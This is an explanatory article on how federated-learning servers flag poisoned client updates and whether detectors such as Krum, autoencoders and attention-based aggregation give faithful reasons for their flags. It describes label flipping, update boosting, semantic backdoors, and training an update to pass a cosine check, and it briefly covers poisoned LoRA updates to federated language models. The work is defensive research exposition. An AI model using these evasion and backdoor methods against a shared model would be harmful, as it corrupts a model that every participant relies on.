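# Explaining why client updates are flagged in federated learning

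## Federated learning, poisoned updates and what a flag has to explain

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. The owners, called clients, may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. Medical researchers soon adopted it because privacy rules often stop hospitals from pooling patient records. *Federated Learning Enables Big Data for Rare Cancer Boundary Detection* (2022) describes a model that 71 healthcare institutions trained together to outline glioblastoma,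 a rare brain tumour, on scans from 6,314 patients.

Federated learning protects clients' data by keeping it from the server, so the server cannot check it. A client can send an update that damages the model for everyone, and the server receives only a long list of numbers. Many proposed defences therefore include a detector that flags, or picks out, suspicious updates and either excludes them or gives them less weight. Some detectors also give a reason for the flag, and judging that reason requires knowing what information the detector used.

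### One training round

A round begins when the server picks a group of clients and sends them the current parameters, $w_t$. Client $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples, usually in several passes, to get its own parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$. The client's update is the difference, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. It has one entry for every parameter, so even the small digit-recognition network McMahan and colleagues used yields an update of about 1.7 million numbers.

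The server then combines the updates by federated averaging:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples held by the clients in the round. McMahan and colleagues write the rule as a weighted average of the clients' models, which is equivalent because the weights $n_k/n$ add up to one. The server sends out the new parameters and the next round starts.

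A client with more data has more influence, and data in real federations can be split very unevenly. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) reports that in Fed-ISIC2019, a benchmark of skin-lesion images from six centres, one centre holds 53.4% of the training images and the smallest holds 1.9%. In this field, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything, whether through malice or malfunction.

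Plain averaging has no protection against such a participant. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single hostile client can set the average to any value it wants if it knows what the others will send, however many honest clients there are. It subtracts the others' weighted contributions from its target, divides by its own weight, and submits the result.

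### How clients poison the model

The simplest attack, **label flipping**, requires no knowledge of the model. A client changes the labels on its own training data and then trains as instructed. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues simulated 50 clients training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and had some of them relabel all their airplanes as birds. The share of airplanes that the shared model recognised fell by 10.2 percentage points when 10% of clients did this, and by 48.3 points when 30% did.

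Such an attack barely lowers overall accuracy. When 40% of clients relabelled dogs as cats, the shared model stopped recognising dogs altogether, but its accuracy across all ten classes fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Researchers still disagree about how much label flipping matters in practice. The 2026 review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* cites later findings that poisoning through false labels can be largely ineffective in federated training, since averaging may dilute it.

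In **model poisoning**, the client manipulates the update itself, which lets it avoid the dilution. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) starts from simple boosting, in which the client multiplies its update before sending it. If the client has a tenth of the total weight, multiplying by ten cancels the dilution.

A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a chosen trigger. In a well-known example from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), the poisoned model labels cars with a racing stripe as birds and handles every other picture normally. The stripe is what *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) calls a semantic trigger, a natural feature of the input rather than an artificial pattern that the attacker adds. "Backdoor" describes the attacker's goal rather than the method,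 so a client can mislabel its own pictures of striped cars, edit its update, or do both.

### From an update to an anomaly score

A detector reduces each update to a single number, its anomaly score, and usually compares it with a threshold. Detectors differ considerably in what this score measures.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, measures distance to other updates. Suppose $n$ clients report and the server expects at most $f$ of them to be hostile. For each update, Krum finds the $n-f-2$ closest other updates, a set written here as $N(i)$, and adds up the squared distances:

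$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

Krum keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates. For example, if a model has one parameter and five clients send the updates 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 4.0, then with $f=1$ each update has two neighbours. Krum keeps 1.1, which scores 0.02, while 4.0 scores 14.6.

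Blanchard and colleagues ignored the more distant updates because two hostile clients could cooperate if every distance counted. One would send an extreme vector that drags the average of all the updates away from the honest group, and the other would submit that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance to the other updates. However, their proof that Krum resists hostile clients assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, scattered around the direction that actually improves the model.

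Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length. For an update $\Delta_i$ and a reference vector $r$, such as the average update, it is

$$\cos(\Delta_i, r) = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot r}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

and runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite). A detector can use one minus this value as the anomaly score. The choice of measure decides which attacks are visible. A client that reverses the sign of its update leaves the length unchanged, so a limit on length lets it through, while its cosine similarity changes sign. A boosted update is the other way round: it is far too long and points exactly where it did before. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can train its model to satisfy a cosine check, by adding the check to its own training objective.

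The third kind of score comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild it. After training on ordinary updates it rebuilds similar ones well and strange ones badly. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, picked 3,000 weights at random from one layer of each client's model and passed them through such a network. The squared difference between input and output is the reconstruction error, $\mathrm{Err}_k$, and the anomaly score is

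$$A_k = \frac{1 + \mathrm{Err}_k}{1 + \min_j \mathrm{Err}_j}$$

so the most ordinary client in the round scores exactly 1. The server can shrink a client's weight as its score rises, or drop every client above a threshold such as the round's mean or median score.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, built a successor that excludes every client whose error exceeds the mean error of the round. Unless all the errors are equal, at least one is above the mean, so the rule excludes someone even when every client is honest. The rule suited their tests, in which between 20 and 50 of every 100 clients were attackers, and the detector removed nearly all of the damage. In a round without attackers, part of the explanation for a client's flag would be that the rule excludes at least one client whenever the errors differ.

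### Honest clients that look anomalous

All of these scores treat an unusual update as suspicious. That works tolerably when clients hold similar data, but usually the data are uneven ("non-IID" in the papers), meaning that their distributions differ from client to client, and honest updates then differ too. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) gives hospitals that specialise in different diseases as a typical case.

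*Training Together, Diagnosing Better* (2025) reports a federation for collagen VI-related dystrophies, a group of rare muscle diseases, with one American and one British dataset. Suppose a hospital that treats these diseases instead joins several general hospitals to train an image classifier with one output for them. Training pushes that output down at the general hospitals, where the label almost never occurs, and moves the same parameters in the opposite direction at the specialist hospital, where it is common. The specialist hospital's training also changes earlier parts of the network to pick out features that are of little use to the other hospitals.

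The specialist's update therefore points in a different direction from the others. In the toy example above, it could be the client at 4.0. Krum finds no close neighbours for it, its cosine similarity to the average is likely to be low, and an autoencoder trained only on ordinary updates may fail to reconstruct it. The scores are correct that the update is unusual, but it also carries information the other hospitals lack.

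Malkani tested this with eight ways of combining updates on three medical datasets from real hospitals. When they ignored dataset size, several robust rules discounted whichever institution's update lay furthest from the consensus. In a heart-disease dataset from four hospitals, this was the Swiss hospital, the smallest, with 6% of the training data. In the breast-cancer and skin-lesion datasets, the rules tended to discount larger institutions, so small size alone does not explain which institutions lose influence.

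The same experiments suggest how much accuracy a model loses when a hospital is wrongly excluded. Malkani retrained each federation's model with one hospital left out. Without its largest hospital, the heart-disease model lost 15.0 to 19.1 points of accuracy, depending on the rule, and the skin-lesion model lost 7.5 to 10.4 points of balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes). These were simple models, so the figures may not carry over to large networks. But medical federations are small, often three to six hospitals, so each hospital matters. A federation can also be too small to use Krum, which needs at least $2f+3$ clients to handle $f$ bad participants. With four hospitals, it cannot be used against even one.

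Evidence is mixed on whether a better detector would solve the problem. In tests in the 2020 paper by Li and colleagues, honest updates lay much closer to normal than malicious ones, even though the data were quite uneven, with most clients holding only two of the ten digits. However, the attacks they plotted, added noise and reversed signs, were crude. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) found that defences which examine updates misclassified legitimate ones on uneven data. It promotes a rival approach, so its comparisons call for some caution, but *FedGuard* (2025) also describes similarity-based defences as degrading badly when data are very uneven.

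Uneven data can also hide attackers. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that when honest updates form separate groups, Krum may treat an attack placed between them as the honest consensus. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that permanently banning flagged clients could shut out some honest ones.

### What "why was this client flagged?" can mean

If honest and hostile clients can both score high, a high score alone does little to distinguish them, and someone will ask why an update was flagged. The people who ask may want quite different explanations.

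They may want to know **what in the update raised the score**. This is a question about the detector, and the server can answer it with arithmetic if the detector is simple. Krum's score is a sum, so the server can list how much each neighbour and each parameter contributed. For the 2019 autoencoder, the answer must lie among the 3,000 sampled weights, because the calculation used nothing else from the client's model. Attention weights, which some newer detectors compute from learned similarity scores, seem to give the same kind of answer. But a list of parameters means nothing to most readers. If the server grouped the parameters by output, it might report that the specialist hospital's score came mostly from the rare-disease output, which a doctor could use.

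They may instead want to know **what the client's model has learned**. To find out, the server applies the update to the shared model and studies how the result behaves on reference data, the small sample that the server holds. It might find that the model now attends to racing stripes. This can be useful even if the detector never examined behaviour, but in that case it doesn't explain why the score was high. A clean result also doesn't prove that the client is honest. Bhagoji and colleagues produced visual explanations of decisions by honest and poisoned models and found them nearly indistinguishable. A backdoor also has no visible effect on inputs without its trigger, so reference data with no striped cars will show nothing wrong.

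Or they may want to know **whether the client meant harm**. Malkani lists hardware faults, miscalibrated imaging equipment and label-mapping errors among the causes of corrupted updates, alongside compromised hospital systems. Li and colleagues likewise classed both malfunctioning and malicious clients as "abnormal". If a hospital's export script swaps two diagnosis codes, the resulting training set is the same as one a label-flipping attacker would have made, and the same training procedure produces the same update from it. No computation on that update can distinguish the accident from the attack, so evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as system logs or a conversation with the hospital.

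An explanation can answer one of these questions well and leave the others open. An exact breakdown of a Krum score may not reveal whether the model contains a backdoor, and a heat map that exposes a backdoor does not show who put it there. Answering the first two questions also requires the server to see each client's update. Secure aggregation is a protocol designed to prevent this by revealing only the sum of the updates.

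### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can address the right question and still be wrong in a way that is hard to notice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that researchers often conflate. An explanation is **faithful** if it states what the decision depended on. It is **plausible** if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

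An explanation can be plausible, and even useful, without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that classifies texts and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights, and they make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

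A review board would readily accept "This hospital's labels appear to be flipped" as the reason for a flag, but that explanation would be false if a rare disease had raised the client's score. Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about judges who use predictions of reoffending, suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge takes it for the system's real reasoning.

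They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Faithfulness has to be tested on the detector itself, for example by removing the supposedly decisive input and checking whether the decision changes. They expect few explanations to pass such tests completely, and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. Sometimes the detector's design alone can rule out an explanation. The 2019 autoencoder took only weights from the last convolutional layer as input, so an explanation that traced its score to the first layer would be unfaithful, however sensible it sounded.

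## Attention weights over client updates

Fixed measures such as distance and cosine similarity apply the same rule regardless of which attack is expected. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes similarity checks as a common defence, often paired with trust scores that give more weight to clients whose updates consistently look benign. It adds that such defences often tolerate only a certain number of malicious clients and may fail against several types of poisoning.

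A neural network can instead learn from examples which differences between updates matter. Some detectors do this with attention, a mechanism best known from language models. Attention gives each client a weight. How well a weight near zero explains why a client had no influence depends on how the detector computes the weight.

### Queries, keys and values

Attention resembles a search. The **query** describes what to look for, and each item has a **key** to compare with the query and a **value** that holds the content to return. Attention returns a weighted average of all the values, with more weight on better matches, rather than only the value of the best match.

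For a query $q$, keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, the usual formula is

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each key. The product $q \cdot k_i$ is large when the query and the key point the same way. The formula for $a_i$ is a softmax: the exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to one. Queries, keys and values usually come from the same raw data through transformations that the network learns in training.

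In a federated server, the values can be the clients' updates and the keys can be summaries of those updates. The query is the server's current estimate of an honest update. The output is a weighted average of the updates, as in federated averaging, but the weights come from learned similarity instead of the size of each client's dataset.

### How attack-adaptive aggregation computes its weights

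Wan and Chen built a detector of this kind in *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation* (2021). It first shortens the updates, because a small network can't process vectors with millions of entries. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most and describes each vector by its position along those directions. Wan and Chen apply PCA separately to each layer of the shared model and combine the resulting short lists of numbers into a condensed update, $z_i$.

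PCA discards information, which limits what we can truthfully say when explaining the weights. If an attacker's change lies along a direction that PCA drops, the detector cannot react to it.

The server next takes the median of the condensed updates as its query. This median is a first estimate of the honest update, chosen because a few extreme clients can move a median much less than an average. With the five one-parameter updates from the Krum example (1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 4.0), the average is 1.74 and the median is 1.2. However, the median also ignores an honest minority. If four hospitals' updates lower a parameter and a specialist hospital's update raises it, the first estimate does not reflect what the specialist hospital learned.

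Two learned encoders, which are small neural networks, then transform the query and the condensed updates. The alignment score of client $i$ is the cosine similarity of the results:

$$s_i = \cos\big(f_Q(q),\, f_K(z_i)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ is the query encoder and $f_K$ the key encoder. The score can be very different from the cosine similarity of the vectors before encoding. Suppose the query is (1, 0.1) and a client's condensed update is (1, −0.1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so a fixed measure would find almost no difference. If both encoders have learned to multiply the second number by 20, the comparison is between (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the score drops to −0.6. An encoder can therefore bring out a small but informative difference, but nobody can interpret the score without knowing what the encoders do.

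The server turns the scores into attention weights with a scaled softmax:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(c\,s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(c\,s_j)}$$

The constant $c$ controls how sharply the weights favour the best-aligned clients. Cosine scores range only from −1 to 1, so without $c$, a client with the highest score would get only about seven times the weight of a client with the lowest.

Even a scaled softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the server truncates every weight below $\varepsilon/n$ to zero, where $n$ is the number of clients, and flags the clients whose weights it truncates. An equal share would be $1/n$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the server drops any client whose weight is less than half an equal share.

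The server then averages the condensed updates with these weights, uses the result as a new query and repeats the scoring. Each pass should bring the estimate closer to the honest updates if the first estimate was accurate enough to identify the honest clients. After the last pass, the server combines the clients' updates using the final weights.

### A worked round

Suppose five clients have the alignment scores below, with $c = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The cut-off is 0.5/5, or 0.1. The last column shows what the weights would be with $c = 1$.

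| Client | Alignment score | Weight with $c = 10$ | Weight with $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.506 | 0.276 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.307 | 0.262 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.186 | 0.249 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.0013 | 0.151 |
| 5 | −0.60 | nearly 0 | 0.062 |

With $c = 10$, the server keeps the first three clients and removes the other two. The algorithm does not rescale the remaining weights, so here they add up to slightly less than one.

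Client 5's update points away from the estimate and may well be hostile. Client 4's update points broadly the same way as the estimate, though less closely, and could come from an honest hospital with unusual patients. Truncation gives both a weight of exactly zero, so a server that records only final weights can't tell them apart. It should also keep the alignment scores, which would show a reviewer that client 4 was a much milder case, though not whether it was honest.

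Whether client 4 is removed depends on $c$. With $c = 1$, it keeps a weight of 0.151 and stays in, while client 5 still falls below the cut-off. In this example, client 4 stays in if $c$ is below roughly 1.95. Its removal is therefore partly due to a setting that an engineer chose, and a report on the client's update alone would leave that out.

A client's weight also depends on the other clients, because the softmax divides one total among everyone in the round. If client 1 dropped out and the other scores stayed the same, client 2's weight would rise from 0.307 to 0.621 without any change in its update. A score that is acceptable in one round can lead to a flag in another. Client 3 has a weight of 0.186 with a score of 0.80. In a round of ten clients where the other nine all score 0.90, the same score would give a weight of 0.039. The cut-off in that round would be 0.05, so the server would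 remove the client.

"Client 3's alignment was 0.80" is therefore an incomplete reason for any decision about client 3. A faithful account must also include the other clients' scores, the value of $c$ and the cut-off. The server has all of these, so it can explain the last part of the calculation exactly. It is harder to explain why the encoders produced a score of 0.80 or 0.30, and the weights do not contain that information. In other uses of attention, researchers also dispute whether the weights explain a network's output at all.

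### Staged attacks as training data

Training the encoders requires updates correctly labelled as honest or malicious. A real federation rarely has such labels, because its operators don't know which past clients were attackers. Wan and Chen instead have the server simulate a federation with its own data and make some of the simulated clients attack, so the correct labels are available. Training then adjusts the encoders so that the attention weights favour the honest updates.

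The simulation determines what the detector will later treat as honest. If all the simulated honest clients have similar data, training does not teach the encoders to distinguish an honest specialist from an attacker, because it includes no examples of honest specialists. A server could simulate specialists too, but it would need suitable data, which it may not have for a rare disease.

A detector that blocks every staged attack may still flag honest clients, so its success against attacks is only weak evidence about why it flagged a particular client.

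Wan and Chen train the detector on a set of plausible attacks, but a real attacker can choose a trigger that the server did not simulate. They suggest a smaller $c$ for unfamiliar attacks. A smaller $c$ spreads the weights more evenly, as the table shows, so the result depends less on scores that may be wrong. But it also leaves more weight with any attacker that stays above the cut-off.

Later researchers have used similar training without attention over updates. *FedLNS* (2026) describes Safe-FedLLM, a defence for federated language models whose clients train LoRA updates, small sets of parameters added to a large model. Safe-FedLLM extracts features from these updates and, before deployment, trains a separate classifier on labelled benign and malicious examples. *FedLNS* points out that this makes the defence reliant on labelled samples, a dependence it shares with Wan and Chen's detector.

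*Robust Federated Inference* (2025) also trains a network to withstand attacks, but this network combines the predictions that each client's trained model makes for an input, not the clients' updates. It is trained to perform as well as possible when an attacker can alter up to $f$ of the predictions in any way. The network uses the DeepSet architecture, so its output does not depend on the order of the clients. If the server explained why it discounted a client, the explanation would be about a prediction and not directly about an update.

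### Which layers the detector relies on

Wan and Chen call their method interpretable, and they base this claim more on the key encoder than on the attention weights. The key encoder's first layer has a set of weights for each number in the condensed update. Each of those numbers belongs to a known layer of the shared model, because PCA worked on one layer at a time. For each of the shared model's layers, Wan and Chen add up the absolute values of the corresponding encoder weights, and they name the layers with the largest totals as the most prominent.

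This could help an engineer understand what the trained detector is sensitive to in general. For instance, if the totals were concentrated on a layer that the expected attacks hardly change, the engineer would have a reason to investigate.

This calculation does not explain why the server flagged a particular client. It uses only the detector's own parameters, so it gives the same ranking for every client in every round. Suppose the totals are 6 for the shared model's last layer and 2 for its first layer. If one client's condensed update differs from the others only in the first layer, that layer must account for the client's unusual score, but the calculation would still rank the last layer higher.

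The measure is rough even as a description of the whole detector. A large encoder weight has little effect if the number it multiplies barely varies between clients. Later layers of the encoder can also cancel or amplify the first layer's output, and the measure leaves out the query encoder. To explain one flag, the server would at least have to combine the encoder's parameters with that client's update. For example, it could replace one layer's numbers in the update with those of the current estimate and check whether the client's attention weight rises above the cut-off.

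### Learning the weights together with the model

A server can also learn client weights without attention or staged attacks. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) present one such method, FedLAW, in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (ICLR 2026). They optimise each client's weight while the shared model trains. They object to defences that remove suspected attackers and then weight the remaining clients equally, because those clients may hold too many examples of some labels and too few of others.

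FedLAW looks for the model parameters $\theta$ and weights $w_i$ that give the lowest weighted loss:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w} \sum_i w_i f_i(\theta)$$

Here $f_i(\theta)$ is the loss on client $i$'s data, a measure of how badly the model performs there. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. No weight may exceed a cap $t$, so that no single client dominates the model, and at most $s$ clients may have a weight above zero. By choosing $s$, the server sets in advance the minimum number of clients it will exclude. If it sets $s$ to 8 in a federation of ten, at least two clients get no weight even when all ten are honest.

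Each training step takes two exchanges. Clients first send their gradients, which show how small changes in the parameters would affect their loss. The server uses the current weights to make a trial model and sends it back, and the clients return their losses and new gradients on that model. The server then computes a provisional value for each client:

$$h_i = w_i + \alpha\beta\, g_i \cdot \tilde{g} - \beta f_i(\tilde\theta)$$

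The first term is the client's previous weight. In the second, $g_i$ is the client's first gradient and $\tilde g$ is the weighted average of the new gradients, so the term is large when the client's update would further reduce the group's loss. The third subtracts the client's reported loss on the trial model $\tilde\theta$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the step sizes. The server keeps the $s$ clients with the highest values and adjusts those values to satisfy the cap and add up to one.

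Parsa and colleagues present this formula as an optimisation step, but it also provides an exact account of a flag. Suppose that five clients begin with equal weights and the server may keep three of them:

| Client | Previous weight | Alignment term | Loss term | Provisional value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | +0.05 | −0.02 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.05 | −0.02 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.20 | +0.04 | −0.02 | 0.22 |
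| D | 0.20 | +0.01 | −0.06 | 0.15 |
| E | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.11 |

The server excludes D and E for visibly different reasons. E's gradient opposes the group's direction, while D is excluded mainly because the trial model performs badly on its data, as one might expect from a hospital with unusual patients. A reviewer could act on that difference. The numbers still need careful interpretation, because clients report their own losses and an attacker can report a low one. Parsa and colleagues give a separate proof for the case where attackers falsify both losses and gradients.

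The loss term could be unfair, since it moves weight towards clients whose data the model already handles well. Parsa and colleagues found that honest clients' losses differed very little, even with extremely uneven data. However, they tested on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, so the finding may not hold for a rare disease.

In those tests, 200 simulated clients trained under five kinds of attack, with 10% to 40% of the clients malicious. FedLAW had its largest lead over other defences when there were many attackers. With 40% of clients flipping labels on moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data, it reached 70.5% accuracy, while the best competing defence reached 62.2%. With very uneven data and 40% of clients reversing their gradients, FedLAW reached 59.38% and the best competing defence reached 56.24%. Against an attack that makes small changes designed to look normal, FedLAW only matched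 the strongest alternatives.

The theoretical guarantee covers $b$ hostile clients if there are at least $2b + 2$ clients in total. A federation of four hospitals, one of them hostile, meets this condition, although it is too small for Krum. But the guarantee only bounds the error in the combined update, and the bound loosens as honest clients' data differ more.

FedLAW also gives a reviewer a history of each client's weights, with each weight building on the one before. Parsa and colleagues plot the weights of ten clients over 100 passes of training. The honest clients settle at stable weights, while the attackers stay suppressed. On CIFAR-10, the weights typically stabilised within the first 20 rounds. The early rounds are therefore especially important for an honest client, because once the server has excluded it, its previous weight is zero and it needs better alignment or a lower loss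 than its competitors to return.

### Attention between clients

Some recent work returns to trained attention but applies it to summaries of clients' data instead of their updates. (FeRA, another detector, uses "attention" for a score that involves no training.) In the master's thesis *Trust-Aware Client Scoring in Federated Learning via Contrastive Attention and Representation Clustering* (University of Padua), Sarkhosh (2026) has each client summarise its data before the server compares clients. The client runs its images through a shared network, which produces 2,048 numbers per image, then condenses the results into a single vector and sends it to the server with its update.

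Wan and Chen's detector has one query, the estimated honest update, so it produces one weight per client. In Sarkhosh's design, the server computes a query, a key and a value from every client's vector, then compares each query with every key. With 24 clients, this produces a table of 576 attention weights. Each row shows how much one client's new description draws on each client's description.

The server uses these 576 attention weights to mix the clients' values, and a further learned step turns each mixture into a single score. The server then rescales the scores so that the lowest in the round becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In the experiments, it excluded clients that scored below a fixed threshold and averaged the rest. A large attention weight between two clients does not show that either is trustworthy, because the later steps could turn the same weight into a high or low trust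 score.

The rescaling also gives at least one client a score of 0 unless all the scores are equal, so any positive threshold excludes at least one client even when every client is honest. The mean-error threshold in Li and colleagues' 2020 autoencoder had the same problem. Sarkhosh reports no false exclusions in six attack scenarios, but each scenario included two or four attackers, so the lowest score could always go to an attacker.

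Sarkhosh trains the attention network without attack labels, by grouping similar clients into clusters and training the network to assign high trust to clients in large clusters. The loss function penalises high trust for any client whose cluster is at most half the size of the largest one. This rule assumes honest clients form the large clusters. In a federation of ten general hospitals and two specialist hospitals, the loss would penalise high trust for the specialist hospitals however good their data were.

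The method does use labels before deployment. Sarkhosh had a language model, GPT-5, propose 25 combinations of settings for the loss function, and chose the one that best separated known honest clients from known attackers. With the best settings, honest clients had an average trust score of 0.9992 and attackers 0.0105. One poor combination reversed the order, with attackers scoring as high as 0.8007 and honest clients as low as 0.3473. A server without known attackers would have had no direct way to detect this reversal.

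With the chosen settings, every attacker scored below every honest client in all six scenarios, but the fixed threshold still missed one of the two attackers in each of the two milder label-flipping scenarios. The benefit over Multi-Krum, a simpler defence, was also small. In the most destructive scenario, with four attackers on CIFAR-10, plain averaging reached 26.86% accuracy, Multi-Krum 76.17% and Sarkhosh's method 77.12%. In the mildest scenario, Multi-Krum was slightly ahead, at 79.02% against 78.88%. The server can break down Multi-Krum's scores exactly, so on these results a federation that chose Sarkhosh's method would give up a much simpler explanation to gain about one percentage point of accuracy.

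The detector also bases its trust score on the vectors that clients send, while the damage to the shared model comes from their updates. Sarkhosh assumes that attackers change only their training data and otherwise follow the rules, so that poisoned data affect both the vector and the update. An attacker that broke this assumption could send an ordinary-looking vector with a manipulated update. An explanation that traced a low trust score to particular parameters of the update would be unfaithful, because the scoring network never receives the update.

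## Whether attention weights show the detector's reasons

An attention weight shows how much a client's update counted in a round. People often also treat the weight as the reason for the detector's decision. That is a much stronger claim, and whether it is true depends on what the weight multiplies and what the detector does with the result.

### Weights as shares of the average

In *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation*, Wan and Chen multiply each client's whole update by its attention weight, without first transforming the update as many attention networks do. If a client's weight is 0.307, the server adds exactly 0.307 times that client's update to the shared model. This follows from how the server computes the new model, so it doesn't need to be confirmed by experiment.

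A client's influence also depends on the length of its update. In the worked round above, client 4 had a weight of 0.0013 before truncation. If its update were 1,000 times as long as the others, it would still move the model more than any other client. Wan and Chen truncate small weights to zero to prevent this. For each remaining client, the server could report the weight multiplied by the update's length.

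None of this explains why a client's score was low. Wan and Chen suggest that clients could learn which type of anomaly the server suspects, so they can inspect their data. But their algorithm returns only the combined update and one weight per client. To name the type of anomaly, the server would also need something like a classifier trained to tell the staged attacks apart.

*Federated Learning with Dual Attention for Robust Modulation Classification under Attacks* describes a similar 2024 system for recognising types of radio signal. The server computes attention weights between all the clients' models and adds up the weights each client receives from the others. A second attention calculation gives each client another weight, and the server adds the two, using a constant to balance them. An engineer could therefore split a low combined weight into its two parts, but would still not know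 what in the client's model had lowered them.

### Weights inside a detector

A detector can also use attention to combine several pieces of information about one client, such as the layers of its update, measured features or its behaviour in past rounds. Suppose a detector computes an evidence value for each of two layers, where a higher value points more strongly to poisoning, and flags the client if the attention-weighted average of the two values exceeds 1.5. If the weights are 0.9 for the first layer and 0.1 for the second, the server might report the first layer as the reason for the flag.

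Now suppose that both layers have an evidence value of 2:

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 2 = 2, \qquad 0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2$$

If the two weights were swapped, the detector would still flag the client, but a heat map of the weights would highlight the other layer. The server could also drop either layer, give the remaining one a weight of 1, and still get a score of 2, so either layer alone would have been enough to cause the flag.

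The weights do matter if the evidence is 2 in the first layer and 1 in the second:

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.9, \qquad 0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.1$$

Only the first pair of weights leads to a flag. In general, with evidence values $e_1$ and $e_2$ and a weight of $a$ on the first layer, the score is

$$s = a e_1 + (1-a) e_2 = e_2 + a(e_1 - e_2)$$

so the effect of moving weight between the layers is proportional to the difference in their evidence. Someone who sees only the weights cannot know how large that difference is.

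The layer with the largest weight may even count against the flag. If it has a weight of 0.7 and an evidence value of −1, while the other layer has a weight of 0.3 and an evidence value of 8, the score is −0.7 + 2.4 = 1.7. The detector flags the client despite the evidence in the layer with the larger weight. To show how each layer affected the score, the server can report each weight multiplied by its evidence value, here −0.7 and 2.4.

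Those products are informative only if each evidence value comes from one layer. Detectors often pass their inputs through an encoder first, which may mix values from different layers. Suppose the original evidence is 4 in the first layer and 0 in the second, and the encoder replaces both values with their average, 2. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the products are 0.2 and 1.8. The second layer has the larger weight and the larger product, although all the evidence came from the first.

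### The 2019 experiments on text classifiers

Most research on whether attention weights show a model's reasons comes from text classification. In the classifiers studied, an encoder turns each word into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Attention averages the hidden states, and a final step turns the average into a label. A common encoder was the BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, so each word's hidden state can contain information from the whole text.

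Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should produce different outputs. They first compared the weights with gradients that measure how strongly a small change to each word's input would affect the output. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

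On IMDb film reviews, the average agreement between attention weights and gradients was 0.37. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, it was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, agreement rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They acknowledge that gradients are not a perfect standard, but gradients generally agreed better with the effect of deleting a word than attention weights agreed with either.

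They then shuffled each text's weights 100 times, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The output often barely changed, even when one word had originally received a large weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was practically the same.

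Diabetes was an exception. When the network predicted from a hospital discharge summary that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the output considerably. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words were decisive in these summaries. This resembles the two-layer example with unequal evidence, where moving weight away from the stronger layer removes the flag.

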